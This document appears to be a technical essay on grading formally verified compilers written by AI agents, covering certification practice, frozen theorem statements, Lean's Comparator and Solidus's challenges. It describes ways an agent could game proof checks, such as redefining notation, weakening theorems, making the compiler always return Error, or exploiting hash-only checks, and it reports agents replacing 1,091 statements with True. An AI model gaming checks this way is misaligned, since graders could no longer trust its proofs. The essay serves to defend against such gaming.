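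The faults left in a finished compiler are poor evidence of why the agent made them. Suppose an agent makes only honest mistakes, half of which make the proof easier and half of which make it impossible. It has to correct the second half before the proof checker will accept its work. The remaining mistakes will all be ones that made the proof easier, so the result will look as if the agent had gamed the specification. To tell honest mistakes from gaming, a grader needs the project's history as well as its final version, especially the edits the agent made to statements and definitions while a proof was stuck.

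## How auditors and graders accept such a proof

Certifiers were accepting machine-checked proofs before agents wrote any, and the proof was only part of what they examined.

### What certifiers ask for

At the beginning of 2026, CompCert became qualified for use on critical avionics software in the Multi-Function Computer of the ATR 42 and ATR 72 regional aircraft. The relevant standards are DO-178C for airborne software, DO-333 for formal methods and DO-330 for tools. According to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), this is the first time developers of critical avionics software can claim certification credit for using a compiler. Credit means that the compiler's guarantee replaces some checks the standards would otherwise require. For example, engineers who have proved a property of the C source can skip certain tests on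 the compiled code.

The announcement doesn't list the evidence that the certifiers wanted besides the proof. The CompCert project calls the qualification "a huge effort", which AbsInt carried out with guidance from Airbus. The qualification kits that AbsInt sells for its analysis tools give some idea of the work. They contain the tool's requirements, a test plan, test cases, and scripts that run every case and document the results. A separate set of reports, *Qualification Software Life Cycle Data*, describes how the company develops its tools. For an agent-written compiler, the tests would be easy enough to produce, but the development reports would be harder because they would have to explain who controlled the definitions over thousands of agent sessions.

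The closest thing to an official checklist for the proof itself is ANSSI's *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021). ANSSI is the French national cybersecurity agency, and it wrote the document with Inria for Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. Its main rules for proofs are these:

- Evaluators run *coqchk* on the compiled files and everything they import, and confirm from its output that it really checked the main theorems.
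- Evaluators list the assumptions behind the key theorems. Developers may use only the logical axioms in Rocq's standard library.
- Developers may not admit proofs or switch off any of the type checks.
- Developers who assume something about the product's environment must supply a model, however trivial, in which all the assumptions hold.
- Developers must show that each type they define has at least one member, or justify leaving this out.

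The last rule covers a fault that is easy to miss, a type with no values. ANSSI's example is a type of trees in which building a tree always requires two existing trees, so no tree can ever be built. Similarly, if the toy language had addition and division but no numbers, it would have no expressions, and every theorem that begins "for every expression e" would be true.

The document also contains a small mistake of the kind that it is meant to prevent. To illustrate the rule about models, it describes permissions that can be merged, and represents them by numbers. Permission c allows action a if c ≥ a, and merging two permissions takes the larger number. One of the assumptions is that if neither permission allows an action, the merged permission doesn't allow it either:

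    needed:     if c₁ < a and c₂ < a, then max(c₁, c₂) < a
    printed:    if a < c₁ and a < c₂, then a < max(c₁, c₂)

Both lines are true, but only the first shows that the model fits. The slip is harmless because Rocq would require the first line when a developer declared the model. A human reader could easily miss the slip.

Thirteen of ANSSI's 27 rules for developers concern coding style, such as consistent names, explicit brackets and readable proof scripts. These rules help an evaluator who reads the development. For an AI-written proof that nobody will read, they matter mainly in the statements and definitions. ANSSI does not require evaluators to compare the final theorem with an earlier copy, but this comparison is necessary when an agent can edit every file.

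### Freezing the statement

A frozen statement is a theorem statement that the grader fixes, along with all the definitions it depends on, before the prover starts. For the toy compiler, the grader would fix the syntax of expressions, the source rules, the stack machine and the theorem Correct.

The theorem also mentions *compile*, which the agent has to be free to change. *Comparator*, by the Lean FRO (the organisation that develops Lean), describes Lean's tool for this job and calls such a gap a definition hole. For a hole, the tool checks the name, the type and the axioms used, but not whether the definition is sensible. The Lean FRO warns that submitters can exploit this. Suppose a task asks whether a conjecture P is true, and the submitter must fill in an answer A and prove that P and A are equivalent. The submitter can fill in P itself, without settling whether P is true. An agent could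 similarly submit a compiler that always returns *Error*, so the frozen set for a compiler must include totality and the forward half of the theorem as well as Correct.

After the agent has finished, the grader compares its statement with the frozen one. Comparing the text is not enough. Before the kernel sees a statement, the proof assistant elaborates it, which means that it expands notation and fills in whatever the author left implicit. An agent could leave the theorem's text alone and redefine a notation further up the file:

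    text in both files:              compile e = OK c → Ends c v → Yields e v
    frozen, after elaboration:       compile e = OK c → Ends c v → Source.Yields e v
    submitted, after elaboration:    compile e = OK c → Ends c v → True

Comparator therefore works on the elaborated terms. It proceeds as follows:

1. It builds the frozen file and the submission separately, each in a sandbox that limits what the build can write to.
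2. It exports both results as plain data, and does not load Lean's compiled files directly, because a hostile submission could have tampered with them.
3. It checks that every declaration the frozen statement uses, directly or indirectly, is identical in the submission, apart from the holes.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms on the grader's list.
5. It runs the whole submission through Lean's kernel again.

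The grader must not compile the submission in the same place beforehand, because code that runs during compilation could alter the frozen file. Comparator can now also run a second kernel, nanoda, to guard against bugs in Lean's own kernel. For Rocq, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points to the MetaRocq project's separate checker, which has been proved correct.

The elaborator, the part of Lean that turns text into terms, remains a weakness. The Ethereum Foundation points out that an elaborator bug could not make *False* provable but could lead the kernel to verify a valid proof of an unintended statement. Such a bug might affect both the frozen file and the submission, so the comparison would still succeed. A person should therefore read the elaborated form at least once. For Rocq, ANSSI requires evaluators to display implicit conversions when they review a model.

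*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, accepts submissions only through Comparator. Checking one proof about an Erdős problem took 20 seconds on a single processor core in October 2025, including a recheck of Lean's large mathematics library. This is fast enough for a final verdict but slow for training a model on millions of attempts. *AXLE* (2026) describes a faster service that compares the statement and the axioms but assumes that the kernel has checked everything in Lean's environment. A submission that adds unchecked theorems directly to the environment could therefore pass, so a grader should not use this service for the final check.

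Rocq has no single equivalent, but several projects have built their own checks. The tool in *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) encloses the submission in a module and then tries to prove the original theorem outside it by applying the submitted one. If the agent has weakened the theorem, this step fails. *RAIN* (2026) records the target statement before the agent starts and rejects the proof if the statement has changed. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) uses a stricter script that parses the file and allows no change outside the proof body, except for imports from trusted libraries. This rule suits an agent that fills in one missing proof, but not one that writes a new compiler pass, because that agent also has to add definitions.

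All these tools assume that the frozen copy is right. In the online discussion *FRO's new verifier*, Rute (2025) proposed extracting the frozen file automatically from an AI's finished project. Henrik Böving, who developed Comparator, called this "an easy trap for correctness". Rute replied that many proofs arrive without any frozen statement, and that a grader could restate the theorem independently and use the submitted proof to prove the restatement. For a compiler, an independent restatement requires semantics that the agent didn't write.

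### Where trusted definitions come from

The easiest source is a semantics that other people already use. Solidus took its two languages from the work described in Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026). Nethermind began with the Yellow Paper, Ethereum's written specification. Where the official tests contradicted it, Nethermind followed the tests, and where the right correction was not obvious, it consulted KEVM, an older formal model. The finished model of the Ethereum machine passes 22,330 of 22,332 official tests.

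The evidence for the model of Yul, Solidus's source language, is much weaker, because Yul had no official tests and Nethermind wrote only a small set by hand. The published model also left out gas, the instructions that create new contracts, and those that inspect a contract's code. A grader should look first at how Paradigm's modified copy treats these instructions. Nethermind's model describes the machine as of Ethereum's Cancun upgrade, so a frozen definition can become outdated if a later upgrade changes the machine.

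Some hardware has an official machine-readable description. The official RISC-V model is written in a language called Sail, and a project listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, proves that circuits for executing RISC-V instructions agree with it. A compiler proof could use the same model as its target semantics. This would prevent mistakes like Axon's reversed floating-point order, but not mistakes about the operating system, such as using a register that Apple reserves.

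If nobody has written a semantics, an agent can draft one, but someone else should try to break it before anyone freezes it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which agents built proved checkers for the output of automatic solvers. One of the project's semantics failed four of its six rounds of independent review, although the agents' own validator reported full success every time. In the fourth round, a reviewer constructed a symbol name that two parts of the system split up differently, and the system certified a false result. The reviewers backed their findings with counterexample lemmas or complete input files, which are much harder to dismiss than an opinion that a definition looks wrong.

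### Solidus's two challenges

The Spec Hunt is Paradigm's public search for mistakes in its draft Solidity semantics. Under the rules in *About the Spec Hunt Challenge*, an entrant submits a Solidity program and a call to it. A test harness runs the call in the Lean semantics, then compiles the program with the standard compiler, solc, and runs the call on a real Ethereum machine. It compares the outcome, returned data, event log and stored values from the two runs. If they differ for a new reason, an AI agent repairs the semantics and the entrant gets a point, but no prize money.

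In *Submission ea322e4c*, 0xalpharush (2026) found a typical fault in the Lean semantics. A contract stores the text "abc", treats it as a list of bytes and overwrites the first byte with 65, the code for "A". The real machine returns 65. The Lean semantics stopped with an error because it supported this kind of access for byte arrays but not for text. A compiler proved correct against that semantics would have had to reproduce the error.

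Paradigm's *Break the Formal Semantics* reports that the ten leading entrants had 252 confirmed findings from 944 attempts by 23 October 2026. The semantics failed to run some of the programs they found, and on others it gave a wrong answer. That is a lot of separate faults for a definition that Lean had already accepted, and it suggests that a person reading such a semantics would have missed most of them. The total doesn't show how many faults are left. To estimate that, a grader would want to know how many attempts each new finding now takes. The challenge also excludes inline assembly and anything that depends on gas, so its results are no evidence about those features.

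The second challenge keeps the theorem fixed and rewards compiled code that uses less gas. Paradigm's *How it works* lists what entrants may not change: the compiler's entry point, the correctness theorems, the semantics, the version of Lean and the scoring scripts. Entrants may rewrite every pass and every internal proof. A private server checks that the frozen files have the right hashes (short fingerprints of their contents), rebuilds the proof, confirms that it uses exactly Lean's three usual axioms, and measures the gas needed to deploy and run a secret set of contracts.

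Entrants set 13 records between 25 and 30 July 2026, cutting the total from 90,698,381 to 60,779,473 gas, or by 33 percent. Paradigm's leaderboard showed no later record on 5 December. By Paradigm's own account, Solidus initially produced almost three times as much bytecode as solc, so there was plenty of waste to remove.

The published checks are weaker than Comparator's. Hashes detect only changes to a file's text, and the frozen entry point has to call passes that entrants may rewrite. If a frozen file imports one of those passes, an entrant could add a notation to the pass that changes what the frozen file's text means. The rules also don't mention rechecking the finished proof with the kernel. Nothing suggests that anyone has exploited either gap, and Comparator could close both.

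The theorem allows the compiler to reject programs, and Paradigm says Solidus deliberately rejects functions whose recursion depth depends on the input. An entrant could make the compiler reject other programs too. The secret contracts would reveal this only if one of them used the affected feature.

### Reading compared with a proof of equivalence

The grader of a port can ask for a proof that each translated definition matches its original, which is a stronger check than review. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* (2026), agents translated all 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a Rocq textbook, into Lean and proved each translation equivalent to its source. CompCert4Lean relies on reviews and tests instead.

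A proof of equivalence has to take place inside one proof assistant, so a tool converts the Lean translation back into Rocq:

    original in Rocq  →  agent's translation in Lean  →  automatic conversion to Rocq
           └──────────────  agent proves these two equivalent  ──────────────┘

The main difficulty is defining "equivalent". Two types are equivalent if values can be converted in both directions without losing anything. This standard is far too weak for theorems, because any two true statements imply each other. Theorem Labs notes that it would make *True* an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". The 1,091 statements that CompCert4Lean's agents replaced with *True* would also have met this standard once someone had proved the originals.

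The solution is to require the parts of the two statements to correspond as well. For the toy compiler, suppose Correct′ is the translation of Correct. The agent must prove this:

    for all compilers K and K′ that correspond:   Correct(K) holds exactly when Correct′(K′) holds

If Correct′ is always *True*, the claim fails for the wrong compiler that turns everything into *push 0*, because Correct(wrong) is false.

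Agents handled 97 percent of the statements alone. A person spent about 15 hours on the six hardest, after which the agents finished the rest. The proofs of equivalence came to about 215,000 lines for 6,000 lines of original statements. At that rate, covering all of CompCert would take a lot of work, but a grader needs to cover only the definitions on which the main theorem depends. Such a proof would also have to connect Lean's floating-point model with CompCert's. According to Wang and colleagues, Lean does not directly support the infinite data that CompCert uses to represent an endless list of events. The proof would therefore have to relate two different representations of these lists.

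A semantics proved equivalent to an original has the same meaning, including any mistakes. Axon has no original semantics to compare against, so reading and testing are the only options unless someone writes a second semantics.

### Grading a new pass

Suppose a grader has frozen the toy language, the stack machine and three theorems: Correct, its forward half and totality. An agent submits a pass that does arithmetic during compilation. The pass first simplifies the two parts of an expression. If both are then numbers, it replaces the expression with its value, unless the expression is a division by zero. The expression 2 + 6 / 3 now compiles to *push 4*.

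The theorems already exclude some likely mistakes. A pass could not be proved correct if it replaced 1 / 0 with 0, or if it rounded −7 / 2 down as Lean's ordinary integer division does.

The grader runs the checks from the cheapest to the most expensive and stops at the first failure:

| Check | What it needs | A faulty submission that it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the hashes of the frozen files | A script | Deletes the source rule for dividing negative numbers |
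| List edits to unproved code and attributes that replace functions at run time | A script | Makes the binary run an unproved version of *compile* |
| Build from a clean copy in a sandbox | A little computing time | Builds only with files left on the agent's machine |
| Run Comparator on all three theorems | A little more | Redefines the notation for "yields", or relies on an admitted lemma |
| Run a second kernel | A little more | Exploits a bug in Lean's own kernel |
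| Compile known programs and run them on the real machine | Test programs with known answers | Produces code that the real machine cannot run |
| Compile hidden programs and measure time and speed | Programs the agent has never seen | Simplifies each part twice, so that compilation time doubles with every level of nesting |
| Read the edits to unproved code | A person's time | Prints a rare instruction wrongly |

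An honest submission from the agent could pass the first five checks. The sixth check includes the program 30000 + 30000. The old compiler produced *push 30000, push 30000, add*, and the new one produces *push 60000*. On the real machine, *push* takes a signed 16-bit number, so the largest value it can hold is 32,767. The assembler either rejects *push 60000* or stores the number as −5,536.

The pass and its proof are correct for the frozen machine, in which *push* accepts any number. The fault was in the machine's definition from the start. It had never caused trouble because the parser rejects numbers above 32,767, so the old compiler never printed one. CompCert's PowerPC model once had a similar gap.

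The agent could change the unproved printer to build large constants from smaller ones, but the theorem would not cover the new code. It is better for the grader to add the limit to the frozen definition of *push* and publish a new version of the frozen files. The old proof then fails for large constants, and because totality still requires code for every expression, the agent has to generate them inside the proved compiler.
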